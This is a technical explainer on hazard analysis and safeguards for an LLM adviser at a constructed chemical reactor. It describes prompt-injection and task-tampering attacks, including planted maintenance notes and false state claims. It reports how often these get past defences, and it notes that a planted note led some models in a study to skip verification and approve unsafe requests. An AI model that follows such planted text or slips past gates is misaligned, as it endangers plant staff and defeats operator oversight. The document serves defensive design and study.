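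The central variable is the cause, which is either an attack or a technical failure. Eight contributory factors influence it:

- Five favour an attack: easy physical access to the sensor, easy network access, software in the sensor, no firmware updates, and no check on the integrity of its data.
- Three favour a technical failure: poor maintenance, no shielding against electromagnetic interference, and a location exposed to severe weather, biological fouling or contact with ships.

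The network also includes test results that an operator can obtain after noticing the problem, such as whether a second sensor is wrong too or whether the sensor works again after cleaning.

Eight yes-or-no factors have 2⁸ = 256 combinations, which is too many to ask experts about. The researchers therefore used a DeMorgan model, which assumes that the factors act independently and needs only nine numbers. The probability of an attack is

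P(attack) = [1 − (1 − *v*₀) × ∏(1 − *v*ᵢ)] × ∏(1 − *d*ⱼ)

Here *v*ᵢ is the probability that the cause is an attack when attack factor *i* is the only factor present, and *d*ⱼ is the probability that failure factor *j* rules an attack out. Each product includes only the factors that are present. *v*₀ accounts for attacks through unlisted weaknesses.

Chockalingam, Pieters and colleagues (2023), in *Probability elicitation for Bayesian networks to distinguish between intentional attacks*, had no usable records of past attacks, so they relied on experts for the factors, tests and probabilities. Five people in a workshop and nine who answered a questionnaire suggested the factors and tests, and a workshop of five experts found nothing to change in the resulting diagram. Ten experts then gave probabilities on a scale that paired words with numbers, and the researchers averaged the available answers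 with equal weights. They present this approach as a general method that reduces the experts' workload.

These are some of the resulting probabilities for a sensor with all five attack factors, before any test results:

| Failure factors present | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|
| none | 97% |
| poor maintenance | 24% |
| exposed location | 24% |
| no shielding | 38% |
| all three | 2% |

The 97% seems too high. Experts told the researchers that Dutch water infrastructure had seen few or no cyber-attacks, and a well-maintained sensor in a sheltered place can still break. The high figure may be partly due to the formula, which has a term for attacks through unlisted weaknesses but none for unlisted causes of failure. The experts may also have estimated how easy an attack would be instead of how likely it was.

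A single maintenance problem lowers the figure from 97% to 24%. That drop may be reasonable for ordinary faults, but an attacker who knew about it could choose a badly maintained sensor to manipulate.

Chockalingam and colleagues demonstrated the network on two invented scenarios. It favoured a technical failure in the first, where the sensor was hard to reach, badly maintained and exposed to fouling, its cable had deteriorated, and it worked again after cleaning. It favoured an attack in the second, because the sensor was well maintained but easy to reach, and another sensor was also wrong.

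Both results are plausible, but they mainly confirm that the network reproduces what the experts put into it. Nearly all the evidence in each scenario pointed the same way, so a neglected sensor that is also easy to reach would have been a harder test. Nobody had tried the network on a real floodgate or a testbed, and Chockalingam and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much an operator should trust its answers. They suggest that other sectors could start from the diagram, but would have to collect new probabilities.

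### A Bayesian calculation for the reactor

The basic calculation is simple enough to do by hand. The odds of manipulation after seeing some evidence are the odds before it, multiplied by the ratio

P(evidence | manipulation) / P(evidence | model fault).

Suppose that manipulation causes 2% of the cases in which the constructed adviser wrongly recommends "continue". The figure is invented, and a real plant's operators would find the true one very hard to estimate. If manipulation and an accidental fault are equally likely to produce this wording, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of manipulation stays at 2%. We can't tell the cause from the advice, however dangerous it is, which fits SAFE's rule of recording effects separately from causes.

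Now suppose an engineer finds that a maintenance note in the document store differs from the approved copy. If this happens in 50% of manipulation cases and 1% of model faults, the ratio is 50. The new odds are

(0.02 / 0.98) × 50 ≈ 1.02,

which is a probability of about 51%. So even after finding strong evidence of manipulation, the engineer would be almost equally justified in believing either explanation. The answer also depends heavily on the starting figure. With the same evidence, 0.2% becomes about 9% and 10% becomes about 85%.

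An unaltered document store is much weaker evidence against manipulation than an altered one is for it, because an attacker could have worked through the sensor data, the model or the display instead. The likelihood ratio is 0.50 / 0.99, so a 2% probability of manipulation falls only to about 1%.

The engineer next finds an unapproved edit of the same note in the edit log. It's tempting to multiply by 50 again, which would raise the probability to about 98%. But the changed file and the log entry are two traces of one edit. A technician who corrected a typing error without asking for approval would have left both. The second ratio has to take the first piece of evidence as given:

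P(log entry | changed file, manipulation) / P(log entry | changed file, model fault).

Since a changed file nearly always comes with a log entry, this ratio is close to 1 and the probability stays at about 51%.

Further details of the edit can still change the estimate. If the account's owner was on leave at the time, and an edit is ten times as likely to fall during the owner's leave under manipulation as under an accidental fault, the probability of manipulation rises to about 91%. The factor of ten assumes that people on leave rarely work, but Mimlitz was on holiday when he logged in. The engineer can ask the account's owner whether they were working.

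Dependence between displays can also hide an attack. If three screens all show a normal cooling flow but take their data from the same server, they count as only one piece of evidence against tampering.

### Records that could tell the causes apart

The diagram of the control structure gives the plant a list of what to record, because the path from the documents and sensors to the console is already on it. For the constructed adviser, five kinds of record would be the most useful:

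| Record | What it could show | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Where each document came from, who changed it and who approved it | that somebody altered a note after approval | an attacker may use a valid account, or get a false note approved |
| The version of the model and of its standing instructions | that the advice changed when the vendor changed something | a vendor may change a hosted model without changing its name |
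| The full prompt, with all retrieved passages | which false statement the adviser received | it doesn't show whether the author believed the statement |
| Sensor readings from an independent path | whether the cooling had really failed | the paths may share a server, or both sensors may be fouled |
| Repeated runs of the same prompt | which input led to the advice | an honest mistake and a lie can have the same effect |

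A hash, a short code calculated from a file's contents, helps with the first of these because in practice any change to the file changes the code. ICS-CERT recommended such checks in 2011 and noted that they also help people troubleshoot corrupted files, so they are useful even without an attack. Because the checks can fill the logs with harmless changes, they work best on files that rarely change. At the reactor, those would be the approved procedures. The maintenance notes change every day, so for them the plant would depend more on knowing who wrote each note.

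Repeated runs can isolate the input responsible. Suppose the engineer runs the saved prompt 20 times and the adviser recommends "continue" in 18 of them. Without the maintenance note, it does so in 1 of 20 runs. The note almost certainly caused the advice, but its author's intent is still unknown. An old note that nobody deleted after the flow meter was repaired and a false one planted by an attacker can contain the same words. Their histories differ, so the engineer would have to look for a work order or a spare part from when the meter was supposedly broken.

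The records also need protection. The Petro Rabigh attackers deleted traces of Triton from engineering workstations after realising that investigators had noticed them. Copies of the logs should therefore be kept where people who can edit the adviser's inputs cannot reach them. However, the saved prompts contain the confidential plant data covered by loss L-5, so every extra copy is another place where outsiders could obtain that data.

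Records help only if someone examines them. Idaho National Laboratory identified 46 observable signs of the Triton attack. The attackers' techniques before the August shutdown produced 41 of these, and the laboratory rated 14 of the 41 as more likely to be noticed in the 90 days before the shutdown. It estimates that noticing them earlier could have cut the time to understand the attack to less than ten days. It also built a Bayesian network that updates the probability of an attack with each new sign. Some signs, such as traffic from the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, have few innocent explanations.

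That estimate is probably optimistic. The laboratory compiled its list from public reports five years later, when the attack was already known. The refinery's staff would have had to pick out the same signs from the ordinary anomalies of a large network, including malware unrelated to the shutdown.

### When manipulation looks like ordinary wrong data

A careful attacker would avoid text that looks suspicious. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks, called task tampering, that fit into the work an AI agent is already doing. In the paper's running example, an agent settles a dispute over a damaged item. The platform's order record authorises a refund of $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims $1,074.99. The agent still does its job of issuing a refund, but the amount is wrong.

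Zhang and colleagues extend the definition of prompt injection beyond instructions. They count planted text as an attack if it tries to influence any decision that its source has no authority to determine, even if it reads like a plain statement of fact. They class a false claim about something the source *is* authorised to determine as misinformation, which usually takes independent evidence to detect.

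At the constructed reactor, a technician has no authority to decide when to cut the feed, so a check on authority could stop a maintenance note that tells the adviser to recommend against cutting it. But reporting a broken flow meter is part of the technician's job, so the same check would let a false report through. It would also stop some honest notes, such as a helpful technician's suggestion to ignore the 90 °C alarm for a week. Authority therefore looks like a good basis for deciding which instructions the adviser should follow, but not for judging intent.

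The benchmark has 90 cases in office work, software development and an online marketplace. In each case, the researchers kept the harmful outcome the same and varied what the planted text was about. They tested five language models without a defence and with several defences, including one called DRIFT, whose isolation component uses a language model to remove suspicious text. These are the average rates of successful attack:

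| What the planted text misrepresents | Refund example | No defence | DRIFT's isolation component |
|---|---|---|---|
| the goal | issue $1,074.99 | 15.0% | 2.4% |
| the rule for deciding | policy adds a $175 repair cost | 21.2% | 5.4% |
| the consequences | a lower refund will trigger a chargeback | 13.7% | 2.7% |
| the available actions | the system can't process a lower refund | 19.0% | 3.9% |
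| the meaning of a reading | the $899.99 shown leaves out the repair allowance | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| the current state | the authorised total is $1,074.99 | 18.6% | 12.1% |

The filter worked well against text about the goal, the kind most earlier tests used. It was much less effective against false statements about the current state or what a reading means. These most resemble the reactor's doctored notes, which contain claims that a meter is broken or that a rising temperature is normal.

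A filter that raises no alarm is probably poor evidence that a false statement was an accident. For two of the models, the isolation component completely removed roughly 80% of the attacks on the goal but only about 30% of those on state or readings. It also removed legitimate text in 1 to 5% of runs. If we take 3% as a rough value, the chance of no alarm is about 70% for a manipulated statement about the state and 97% for an accidental one. The absence of an alarm therefore lowers the probability of manipulation only from 2% to about 1.5%. These rates come from tasks unlike plant operation.

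Tracking the source of each value was far more effective. A defence called CaMeL, which accepts important values only from trusted fields, cut successful attacks to 1.3%, but the agents then completed only 13.3% of their ordinary tasks, compared with 95.3% without a defence. Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for their own setting, and agents might complete more tasks under a better set. A plant could accept some loss of usefulness in an adviser, but not this much.

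The models were better at resisting false claims than at recognising manipulation. When GLM-5 explicitly resisted planted text, it cited the authoritative source about 99% of the time but called the text manipulative in only 18.0% of those cases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the text manipulative in 43.4% of its cases. This supports Young and Leveson's view of prevention, since the models could reach the right decision without judging anyone's intent. But a plant that relied on its adviser to report attacks would miss many of the attacks the adviser resisted.

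Newer models may do better. The benchmark contains no honest mistakes for comparison, so it doesn't measure whether a model can tell them from manipulation, which is the main question of diagnosis. Each request also specified what the decision should be based on, which an operator is unlikely to do during an alarm flood.

### What to do while the cause is unknown

During the alarm, the operator shouldn't spend any of the ten minutes looking for the cause. If the adviser recommends "continue" and the operator no longer knows which readings to believe, stopping the feed is a sensible first action. At worst, the plant loses production (H-3). Opening the reserve cooling first would risk overcooling the reactor while the feed is running. Once the feed is off, the operator can open the reserve line with less concern, and may well need to.

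Once the reactor is safe, the plant should stop using the adviser for that reactor and save the evidence before repairing anything. The evidence is the prompt, the retrieved passages, the version numbers, a copy of the document store and the sensor history from every available path. Deleting the bad note or installing a new model version may be the right repair, but doing either first could destroy the only evidence of what happened.

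Engineers and security specialists should then investigate at the same time. It would be cheaper to call in security only after the engineers had found nothing, but at Petro Rabigh that point never came. Suppose a security check would certainly find an attack and so prevent a second shutdown as expensive as the refinery's. At a 2% probability of manipulation, the check is worth up to

0.02 × $938,000 ≈ $19,000

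in avoided losses of revenue alone. No check is certain to find an attack, which lowers the figure, but the possibility of deaths raises it by far more.

Somebody should also ask the apparent author of the note about it, since a phone call could have prevented the false alarm in Illinois. The phone number should come from outside the plant's network, because the Petro Rabigh attackers had changed numbers in the company's contact lists. A guilty insider would lie, so a denial or an innocent explanation should still be checked against the work orders. Until that check is done, any report that leaves the plant should describe manipulation as unconfirmed.

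The plant may have to decide whether to use the adviser again without ever learning whether the cause was an accidental fault or manipulation. In that case, it should make the repairs for both. It would restore the documents from approved copies, change the passwords of every account that can edit them, correct the search, and rerun the saved alarm to see whether the bad advice returns. The incident record should list the cause as unknown. Recording it as a "mechanical fault" would close the case, and the next engineer to see a strange recommendation would have no reason to reopen it.

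## Turning the findings into safety constraints and checks

An engineer can keep the adviser's recommendation to "continue" from reaching the operator while the cooling is out, even without knowing whether a doctored note or a retrieval fault caused it. The analysts first invert each row in the table of unsafe advice into a constraint on the adviser, just as they inverted the hazards into constraints on the plant. Engineers then write a design requirement that enforces each constraint and a test that would reveal a failure to enforce it.

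### Three rows, from constraint to test

The example reactor needs one more instrument for this. Suppose it has a gauge that measures the pressure difference across the strainer in the cooling-water line, and the gauge's signal reaches the gate without passing through the server that supplies the flow reading. A clogged strainer raises the difference above its normal range, and a stopped pump lowers it to zero.

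| Row | Constraint on the adviser | Design requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | It must not recommend "continue" while the main cooling has failed and the temperature is rising | The gate releases "continue" only if the flow meter and the strainer gauge both show normal cooling | Replay cooling failures with a start-up procedure, an old note or a stale reading in the prompt. "Continue" must not reach the console |
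| 1 | It must recommend the reserve cooling within 3 minutes of the alarm if the main cooling has failed and the temperature is rising | A timer outside the model displays a fixed instruction if no released advice has arrived by the time 8 minutes remain before 110 °C | Slow down, cut off or disconnect the model during simulated alarms. The instruction must appear on time |
| 6 | It must not recommend disregarding the flow meter while the meter is valid | The gate releases this advice only if the strainer gauge contradicts the meter, and the advice expires at the end of the shift | Put a note about a repaired meter in the prompt. The advice must not reach the console |

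The requirement for row 3 omits the operating mode and any reference to documents because continuing is wrong in any mode once the cooling has failed. Row 5, where the cooling works but the temperature is rising, would need a separate rule that includes the mode.

Checking the advice against the strainer gauge works for both row 6 and row 7. Releasing it only if maintenance has an open work order for the meter would block the correct advice in row 7, because a meter that stuck a minute ago has no work order. If the gauge is the faulty instrument, the gate may wrongly release "disregard the flow meter", but it still blocks "continue", because the two instruments disagree.

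The timer for row 1 counts the minutes left before the temperature reaches 110 °C, and the instruction appears when eight minutes are left. If the temperature rises at 2 °C a minute, this happens two minutes after the alarm, one minute before the adviser's deadline. At 2.5 °C a minute, only eight minutes are left when the alarm sounds, so the instruction appears at once. A real runaway accelerates, so a real plant would set the threshold higher.

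The fixed instruction has to depend on whether the main cooling works, because opening the reserve line would overcool a reactor whose main cooling is working. Process engineers might approve wording such as "No advice available. If the jacket flow or strainer gauge is abnormal, open the reserve line fully. If you can't tell, stop the feed." The instruction replaces any earlier recommendation, so an old "continue" doesn't stay on the screen.

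Late advice needs its own rule. If less than seven minutes remain, the gate releases "open the reserve cooling" only together with "stop the feed".

*From Detection to Action* describes a similar fallback for a system that acts by itself. If the system finds no acceptable plan within a set time, it hands control to the plant's safety system. In simulated faults on a mixing unit, runs took 33 seconds on average with GPT-4.1-mini and 41 seconds with GPT-4o-mini. Both averages would meet the reactor's deadline, but an adviser's slowest answers would have to meet it too.

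If *n* independent test runs all pass, the plant can be 95% confident that the true pass rate is at least

0.05^(1/*n*).

The adviser would need 299 runs without a failure to show a pass rate of at least 99%. Running one scenario 299 times with slightly different sensor noise would be much weaker evidence than testing 299 different cooling failures. The tests also need cases in which the advice is right, such as "continue" when cooling is healthy, because otherwise a gate that blocked everything would pass.

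### Writing the constraints as formal rules

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to derive rules from STPA that software can enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent can list and change events and send emails, so it acts instead of advising. In one invented conversation, it moves a work meeting that clashes with a medical appointment and tells the user's colleagues what the appointment is for.

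The analysts start from stakeholders and losses, as in the reactor's STPA, and derive requirements in ordinary language, such as keeping private information out of notification emails. They then rewrite each requirement as a specification precise enough for a program to check. These specifications restrict where information may flow or the order in which actions may occur.

Software outside the agent intercepts each tool call and applies rules of four kinds. The same kinds would suit the constructed reactor:

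| Rule | Calendar agent | Constructed adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Block | private details may not flow into an email | "continue" may not appear when either cooling instrument is abnormal |
| Require | an email to every attendee must follow each change | a fresh flow reading must precede each recommendation |
| Allow | the first notification needs no confirmation | "open the reserve cooling" needs no second person if both instruments show a cooling failure |
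| Confirm | the user decides whether to include private details | a technician confirms "disregard the flow meter" |

The rules depend on labels that show what each tool can do, whether its data are confidential and whether its output is trustworthy. Doshi and colleagues want the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, to require these labels.

They checked the idea in Alloy, a language for describing a system in logic. Its analyser searches every sequence of steps up to a chosen length for one that breaks a specification. It quickly found leaks of private data without the rules, and found none after they added them. It also confirmed that the agent could still do useful work, such as rescheduling an event and notifying people.

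This is good evidence that the rules fit together, but it assumes the labels are correct. A false maintenance note from an authorised technician would carry the label "trusted" and pass. Doshi and colleagues had not yet built the software that would intercept calls in a running agent. They also write that in safety-critical settings it may be right to give agents very little autonomy or not use them at all.

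At the reactor, the adviser produces text, so a program can apply such rules only if the model submits each recommendation as a structured call, which the console then displays in fixed wording. The explanation underneath could still contradict the recommendation, for instance by adding that there is no hurry. The program also can't intercept a call that the model never makes, so row 1 needs a timer to catch missing advice.

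### How much the check adds to the model

Alhazmi measured how much of the safety came from the model, which itself acted on the simulated plant, and how much came from the validator, which checked the model's actions using fixed limits and a forward simulation. Claude Sonnet 5 at high effort succeeded in all 39 episodes with the full validator. It succeeded in all 39 again when Alhazmi removed the forward simulation, and again when he removed the whole validator.

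In the original episodes, the simulation rejected no proposals, and the fixed limits rejected three, all at the limit or barely past it. In the repeat, the model's original proposals went through and did no harm.

The validator added no measurable safety for this model, but this doesn't show that the model alone kept the plant safe. Even without the validator, the model could not move a valve directly. It could choose only from a list of bounded set-point changes, prepared protective functions, approved procedures, shutdown and no action. The scripted rule table also kept the plant within its limits, so the prepared functions probably account for much of the safety. Even if all 39 episodes were independent, 39 without a failure are too few to rule out a failure rate of up to about 7%.

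The validator rejected more actions from the weaker configurations, with up to 27 rejections for GLM-5.2, but Alhazmi didn't repeat those runs without the validator. Three of the 156 episodes across all the models ended in a trip, and in those three the validator had accepted every action that the software applied. In one of them, GLM-5.2 intervened in a disturbance that would have settled by itself, and drained a vessel. In another, it made the right diagnosis and activated the right protective function, then changed its diagnosis and caused a trip. Each action looked acceptable by itself, and the validator did not assess the sequence.

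The design of the simulation check matters even more for the reactor. The check rejected an action if the simulated plant would do worse with it than with no action. Such a check could never reject "continue", because "continue" means taking no action. The reactor's gate therefore has to compare "continue" with an absolute condition, such as normal cooling, or with the other available recommendations.

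A fixed list of recommendations would help with other errors. In *From Detection to Action*, GPT-4o-mini failed in 9 of 60 runs on the mixing unit, although it never omitted a pump or valve it needed to switch on. In one fault scenario it also started the main pump, which was degraded, and half of those runs failed. The paper suggests limiting the model to the equipment its chosen recovery path allows.

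Letting the model try again was less reliable. Of the degraded-pump runs that needed a correction, only 44% succeeded after feedback. At the reactor, each retry would also use up some of the three minutes, so the gate should probably allow only one.

### Gates that rely on the adviser's evidence

Rafy (2026), in *TwinGridShield*, tested a gate for systems that act on an electricity grid. The gate tries each command on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, and releases it only if the simulated network stays within its limits. In place of a language model under attack, Rafy used a random source set to produce an unsafe command 84% of the time.

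In 500 trials, the source proposed 421 unsafe commands. A format-only check let all of them through, a filter for suspicious phrases let 210 through, and the gate let none through. Rafy explains that the gate's result shows only that the software follows its own rule, because the same simulation decided which commands counted as unsafe.

The more informative test introduced errors into the gate's model of the grid. When load readings were wrong by up to 20% in either direction, the gate accepted 5.63% of the unsafe commands. When the lines could carry 20% less power than in the gate's model, it accepted 30.09%, and even a 5% overestimate of capacity led it to accept 10.24%. The load errors partly cancelled out because they went in both directions, whereas the capacity of every line was overestimated. The reactor's engineers should therefore be more concerned about a reserve line that takes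 six minutes to cool the tank, when the gate's model has it taking four, than about a slightly noisy thermometer.

An attacker can choose the error. Xia (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Assurance*, studied requests to let solar installations feed more power into a simulated distribution grid, which can push the voltage too high. The system acts, because the simulated grid carries out whatever the gate approves. The agent and an ordinary gate use the same estimate of the grid's state, so false data can mislead both. Xia tested several gates on 1,654 requests, all of them deliberately close to the voltage limit:

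| Gate | Unsafe requests approved, false data from attacker | Unsafe requests approved, accidental wiring-record error | Safe requests rejected, clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation with a test for bad data | 95% | 42% | 3% |
| The same with a 0.5% safety margin | 71% | 13% | 51% |
| The same with a 1% safety margin | 22% | 0% | 100% |
| Second reading from the same source | 94% | 41% | 3% |
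| Independent meters, compared with the estimate | 58% | 40% | 4% |
| Independent meters, used to recalculate the voltage | 3% | 28% | 21% |
| The same with a small trial step first | 3% | 12% | 22% |

Rereading the compromised source was almost useless because the attacker could repeat the false data. Larger margins blocked the attack only by blocking most of the safe requests too. The independent meters helped most when they could override the estimate. In a separate comparison with false rejections held roughly equal, a gate that blended the meter readings into the estimate approved 32% of the unsafe requests, while one that let the readings override the estimate approved 8%. For the reactor, the software should therefore block "continue" when the strainer gauge reading is abnormal, rather than average that reading with the flow reading.

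The best gate rejected 22% of safe requests. These rejections were concentrated right at the limit, which makes the rate less alarming, but a plant would still need to measure how rejections affect its own operation.

The best gate was less independent than it first appeared. It measured the present voltage independently but used the attacker's data to predict how much the voltage would rise. When Xia designed attacks for this gate, 87% of the unsafe requests got through. Xia then based the prediction on the operator's own settings, which cut the figure to 20%.

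In the accidental error, the records assigned an installation to the wrong one of the grid's three phases, and the independent meters relied on the same records. Similarly, if the reactor's tag list assigned both cooling instruments to another vessel's water line, their readings would agree but both be wrong. Xia writes that the evidence can't show whether an error is malicious or accidental, so the gate has to handle both.

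Xia also put three Claude models in the agent's place and gave them access to the independent meters. Without a gate, the models usually checked the meters on their own, and the false data alone led to no violations. But a planted note saying that verification was unnecessary led two of the models to approve unsafe requests. Across 330 unsafe requests, including those with planted notes or record errors, eight ended in a violation without the gate and one with it.

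In a further experiment, the models could call the gate as a tool. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in 93% of episodes and Sonnet 5.5 in all of them. Making the call compulsory did not reduce violations, because nearly all the remaining violations were requests that the gate had wrongly accepted. A compulsory gate may therefore add little on an average day if the model is already careful. The reactor's gate should still be compulsory, because it adds little overhead and one doctored note or a model update could stop the adviser from calling it voluntarily.

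### Operator approval and abstention

*A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos, 2026) describes the system closest to the reactor's adviser, which runs on a digital twin of the Greek transmission grid. It advises by answering control-room questions and does no switching. A layer of ordinary software between the model and the twin enforces four rules: only approved tools run, the number of steps is limited, certain tools need the operator's approval, and every number in an answer comes from the tools' results.

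The rules held in all 1,416 test runs with four language models, which puts the pass rate above about 99.8% for this set of tests. When Mylonas and colleagues removed the layer, the model ran the restricted tools without approval in all 45 runs that required it, and only 39.2% of its answers had numbers that the results fully supported. The layer took 12 to 16 milliseconds per request.

These rules govern how the model produces an answer, so an answer can obey all of them and still be wrong. In the main series of 590 runs, the rules never failed, but the system completed only 93.7% of its tasks. The layer inserts the numbers, but the model still writes the commentary around them, so an adviser built this way could correctly display a low jacket flow and still recommend continuing.

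The approval test has a similar limit, because a script played the operator and approved the requests. The test shows that the software waits for approval, but not that a person would refuse requests that should be refused. The restricted tools also ran only a simulation or a forecast, so a mistaken approval would not have endangered the grid.

Operator approval is a weak check when the operator has three minutes and sees the same misleading evidence. Doshi and colleagues add that people who receive too many confirmation requests get used to accepting them. At the reactor, a second person's confirmation makes most sense for "disregard the flow meter", which is rare and can affect several shifts. It would also help to limit approvals as the Greek system does, where each one applies to one exact request, works once and expires after five minutes by default.

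The Greek system also withholds the model's answer if fewer than half the expected measurements are available, and shows a message about the missing data instead. It never treats a missing measurement as zero, and it reports a failed simulation as "unavailable" rather than reporting no violations.

Abstention is suitable for questions that can wait. On the reactor, the absence of a recommendation can itself be unsafe, so if the adviser abstains or its recommendation is blocked during an alarm, the system must immediately show the fixed instruction. The operator also needs a specific reason, such as "The flow meter and strainer gauge disagree", because "request rejected" gives them nothing to act on.

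### Protection that works without the adviser

Some unsafe advice matters less if the plant does not depend on it. Suppose the safety instrumented system on the constructed reactor automatically stopped the feed and opened the reserve cooling at 100 °C. The water would take effect four minutes later, at 108 °C, even if the adviser and the operator had both done nothing. The plant would have more unplanned stops, because some upsets that now peak at 102 °C would trip the system. The system has to stop the feed as well as open the cooling, because a false trip that only opened the cooling would cause the overcooling in row 2.

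This approach fits the most relevant official guidance, *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. The US cybersecurity agency CISA published it in December 2025 with eight other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the UK. Operational technology (OT) means the systems that control physical processes. The guidance is voluntary and advises plants to consider whether an established technology would meet the need before choosing AI.

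The agencies write that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions alone and can give operators false information. They expect LLMs to be used mostly in business networks, on data exported from the plant, but also list AI that supports operators' decisions as a possible use.

It is debatable whether the reactor's adviser makes safety decisions. The operator formally makes them, and the agencies write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety. But an operator who follows the advice to "continue" during an alarm has let the adviser make a safety decision. The most sensible reading is that a plant may use an adviser but may not rely on it for protection. When the constructed plant's engineers calculate whether the reactor is safe enough, they should assume that the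 adviser never helps and sometimes gives bad advice.

CISA and its partners recommend keeping a person in the loop for critical actions and training operators to check AI output against other sensors, or even their own senses. For systems that only advise, they suggest passing recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. That would work for a maintenance schedule, but it would take too long for an alarm that needs a response within three minutes, so the checks for such alarms have to be in place beforehand.

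The guidance is more concrete about fail-safes. Plants should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should set thresholds for doing so. Their safety and incident procedures should also cover the new failure states the AI introduces and how to bypass or replace it. For the reactor, a threshold might be two blocked "continue" recommendations in a month. The plant would then switch the adviser off for that alarm until somebody had found the cause.

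### Changes that should reopen the analysis

The agencies warn that AI can become less accurate as new data depart from its training data, and that changes to the production process can affect it. They also recommend updating models regularly. They don't list which changes should send a plant back to its hazard analysis, so the plant has to work that out from what the analysis depends on. For the constructed reactor, the result could be:

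| Change | What to redo |
|---|---|
| New model version, standing instructions or retrieval settings | the scenarios inside the adviser, and every test of its advice |
| New document source | the control structure, the scenarios for faults and manipulation, and tests with false statements from that source |
| New recipe, catalyst or feed pump | the hazards, the contexts and all the time limits |
| Cooling instruments moved to a shared server | the gate requirements and tests for rows 3 and 6 |
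| Fewer operators on a shift, or a rule that they must justify rejecting advice | the adviser's place in the control structure, and the operator's unsafe actions |
| Permission for the adviser to act | the whole analysis |
| An incident, or a recommendation that nobody expected | the scenario that explains it, and whichever earlier step missed it |

A new model version leaves most of the analysis intact, because the table of unsafe advice describes what is dangerous for the reactor, whichever model gives the advice. The plant does have to repeat the tests. To catch silent changes to a hosted model, it can also rerun a fixed set of saved alarms every week. If such a change makes the adviser give a bad answer in 5% of runs, 60 independent runs have a

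1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

chance of producing at least one.

A new document source can affect more of the analysis than it appears to. If the plant adds bulletins from its chemical suppliers, the suppliers can influence the adviser, so the diagram needs another arrow. The adviser may also start recommending an additive that stops the reaction, and this recommendation isn't on the analysts' list. The rule for row 3 still holds because it doesn't depend on documents, but no rule covers the additive until the analysts add it to the table.

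Changes to the process can make good advice useless. If a new recipe heats the failed reactor at 3 °C a minute, even an instant recommendation to open the reserve cooling would come too late to be enough on its own. The adviser and its test scores would not have changed, so a plant that reopened the analysis only after software updates would miss the problem.

Correcting a spelling mistake in a procedure shouldn't trigger weeks of work. Alhazmi recorded hashes of the prompt and test scenarios to freeze them before the experiments, and a plant could do the same with its prompt, approved procedures and gate rules. The person who approves updates could then compare each change with the table and record why it does or doesn't matter.

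Until the plant finishes the new analysis, it can keep the old version or switch off the affected recommendations. This requires the vendor's cooperation, so CISA and its partners advise plants to specify when they can disable AI features and to keep control over disabling them. They also want vendors to tell customers about any sign that a product can give improper advice. At the reactor, such a notice should be reason to reopen the analysis even if nothing at the plant has changed.

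## Judging whether the analysis is good enough

Somebody other than the analysts should review the analysis before the constructed plant relies on its gate rules, and again whenever a change reopens the analysis. The reviewer can't repeat all the work, but can find many common faults in a day with the documents.

### Checks for a reviewer

A reviewer can start by checking that every gate rule traces back through a constraint, an unsafe control action and a hazard to a loss. A rule without that chain has no stated purpose, and someone will eventually delete it. The reviewer should also trace each loss down to the tests.

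This reveals two gaps in the constructed analysis. The team added L-5, the loss of confidential information, when it considered attackers, but never wrote a hazard for it, so no constraint covers the plant data in the prompts. A suitable hazard would be "people without authorisation can read the plant's confidential data [L-5]".

The other gap is that no entry for unsafe advice mentions H-2, a release from the vessel. The omission may be correct, since the adviser's four recommendations could cause a release only by first overheating the reactor, which H-1 covers. But the analysts should record this reason, because it would no longer hold if the adviser could also recommend opening a vent.

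Next, the reviewer reads the contexts. Suppose the table contained this entry:

> The adviser wrongly tells the operator to disregard the flow meter, which could cause an explosion.

The word "wrongly" stands where the context should be, and an explosion is an outcome, not one of the hazards. Inverting the entry gives the constraint "the adviser must not wrongly recommend disregarding the flow meter", which nobody could program into a gate or test. The corrected entry is:

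> The adviser gives the recommendation "disregard the flow meter" while the meter correctly shows that the cooling water has stopped [H-1].

From this an engineer can see that the gate needs a second instrument to show whether the water has stopped.

The causal scenarios should identify causes beyond "model error". "The model hallucinates a meter fault" gives a designer nothing to change except the model. A better scenario is that the model reports a fault because the document store was never updated after the meter was repaired. The plant can fix that gap whichever model it uses.

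Finally, the reviewer looks for the assumptions behind the analysis. The constructed analysis assumes a particular heating rate, particular response times for the operator and the water, and a separate path from the strainer gauge to the gate. Each assumption needs an owner who would notice if it changed.

### A standard and a failed project

A reviewer can also check the work against *J3307_202503 System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), published by SAE, a standards body best known for its work on vehicles and aircraft. *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (Vernacchia, 2025) explains that J3307 divides STPA's four steps into smaller ones, each with objectives, activities and deliverables that the analysts must document. J3307 also covers the facilitator (an experienced person who guides the team) and an implementation plan. A companion document,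 J3187, explains how to do the analysis.

Vernacchia chairs the group that wrote the standard. In *Learnings from Creation of SAE J3307* (2025), he says that 95% of the group's members practise STPA and that they used SAE's FMEA standard as a template. In September 2025 the group was still writing an appendix on security engineering, so J3307 may offer less guidance on analysing manipulation.

SAE says that a team can use J3307 to demonstrate that its STPA was "effective". This claim seems too strong. The deliverables show that the team did each step, but the team in the constructed example could have produced all of them and still overlooked the operating mode.

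The standard is better at revealing missing work. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) reports an audit of a government-funded project that had applied STPA to a high-consequence information system for several years. The engineers were talented, but the results disappointed the sponsor. The audit scored 70 items from J3307 on a scale from 0 (not addressed) to 3 (fully addressed). Of these, 57 scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3, and two did not apply. The total was 12 out of a possible 204 points, or about 6%.

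The engineers used STPA's vocabulary but skipped most of the required activities. Thomas and Young attribute this mainly to the team's lack of an experienced facilitator, formal training and an implementation plan. They acknowledge that SAE published the standard only in March 2025, so the team could not have followed it from the start of the project.

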